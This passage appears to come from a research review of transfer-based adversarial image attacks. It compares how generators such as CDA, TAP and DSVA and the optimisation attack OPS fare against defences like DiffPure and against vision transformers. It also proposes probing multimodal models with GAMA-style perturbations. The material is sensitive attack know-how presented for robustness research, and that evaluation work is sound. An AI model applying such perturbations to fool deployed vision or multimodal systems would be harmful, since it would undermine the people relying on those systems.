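| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| CDA | 42.1 | 31.3 | 94.8 | 70.8 | 32.5 |
| TAP | 41.1 | 29.4 | 97.3 | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| DSVA | 42.5 | 33.2 | 72.7 | 15.3 | 46.9 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 69.4 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

The first two columns overstate the generators' success. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, including mistakes the model would make on the clean picture. Dozens of attacks of very different strengths scored between 39% and 42% on the adversarially trained model, so most of TAP's 41.1% probably comes from such mistakes. HGD, by contrast, stopped I-FGSM almost completely but gave hardly any protection against TAP.

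OPS did much better than the generators against adversarial training, randomised smoothing and DiffPure. Against DiffPure, OPS succeeded on 89% of pictures and TAP on only about a quarter, so testing with TAP alone could make the defence look much stronger than it is. The best generator also depends on the defence. Of the three in the table, DSVA was the strongest against DiffPure and by far the weakest against NRP.

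All of these experiments used single-label classifiers. Results could differ for scenes with several objects, because a blur or a purifier might erase a small bottle but leave the sofa next to it recognisable. Anyone testing a defended scene model would have to record which labels the defence removes from clean pictures, then count only the additional labels lost under attack.

### Vision transformers and multimodal models

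The classifiers in the two Riverside papers are older convolutional networks, mainly VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which date from 2014 to 2016. The only transformers with published scores are the two MS-COCO detectors in the GAMA paper. Aich and colleagues also used CLIP to label a few perturbed pictures, but they had already used CLIP in training that attack.

Wang and colleagues tested CDA and TAP on four vision transformers designed in 2020 and 2021. The table gives success rates at a budget of 16.

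| Victim | CDA | TAP | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 38.3 | 53.5 | 90.6 |
| PiT | 44.6 | 69.7 | 95.3 |
| Swin | 68.7 | 94.1 | 96.3 |
| Visformer | 91.6 | 98.4 | 97.1 |

Generators can therefore fool transformers, at least with a large perturbation budget. Nakka and Alahi's best single generator reached only 25.0% on seven transformers with a budget of 10. The budget and the choice of target models probably each explain part of the difference. Visformer, the easiest target in the table, combines attention with convolutional layers, so perturbations made for convolutional networks may transfer to it more easily.

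The benchmark uses ImageNet-type images and includes neither GAMA nor LPD-Attack. The two Riverside papers don't make up for these omissions, because Aich and colleagues didn't test either attack on a transformer-based multi-label classifier or on a multimodal model that describes a whole scene.

Other researchers have applied an idea similar to GAMA's to models that match pictures with texts. *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) presents a universal perturbation made with a loss that pushes a picture's vector away from its own captions and towards dissimilar texts. Adding this loss consistently raised the success rate in the ablations. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) describes a per-image version for image–text retrieval. It uses PGD to move the picture towards mismatched texts, taken from other pictures in the same batch, and perturbs the captions as well.

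Unlike GAMA, both attacks compare image and text vectors from a single model trained to align them. Their success supports using dissimilar texts against image–text models, but it doesn't show that GAMA's generators would fool the same victim models.

A researcher could test this directly, without new training, by asking a current multimodal model which of the 80 MS-COCO classes appear in a picture before and after GAMA or LPD-Attack perturbs it, then calculating the overlap score from the answers. The model may give different answers about the same picture, so the test should also include repeated questions about clean pictures, as well as random noise with the same budget as the attacks.
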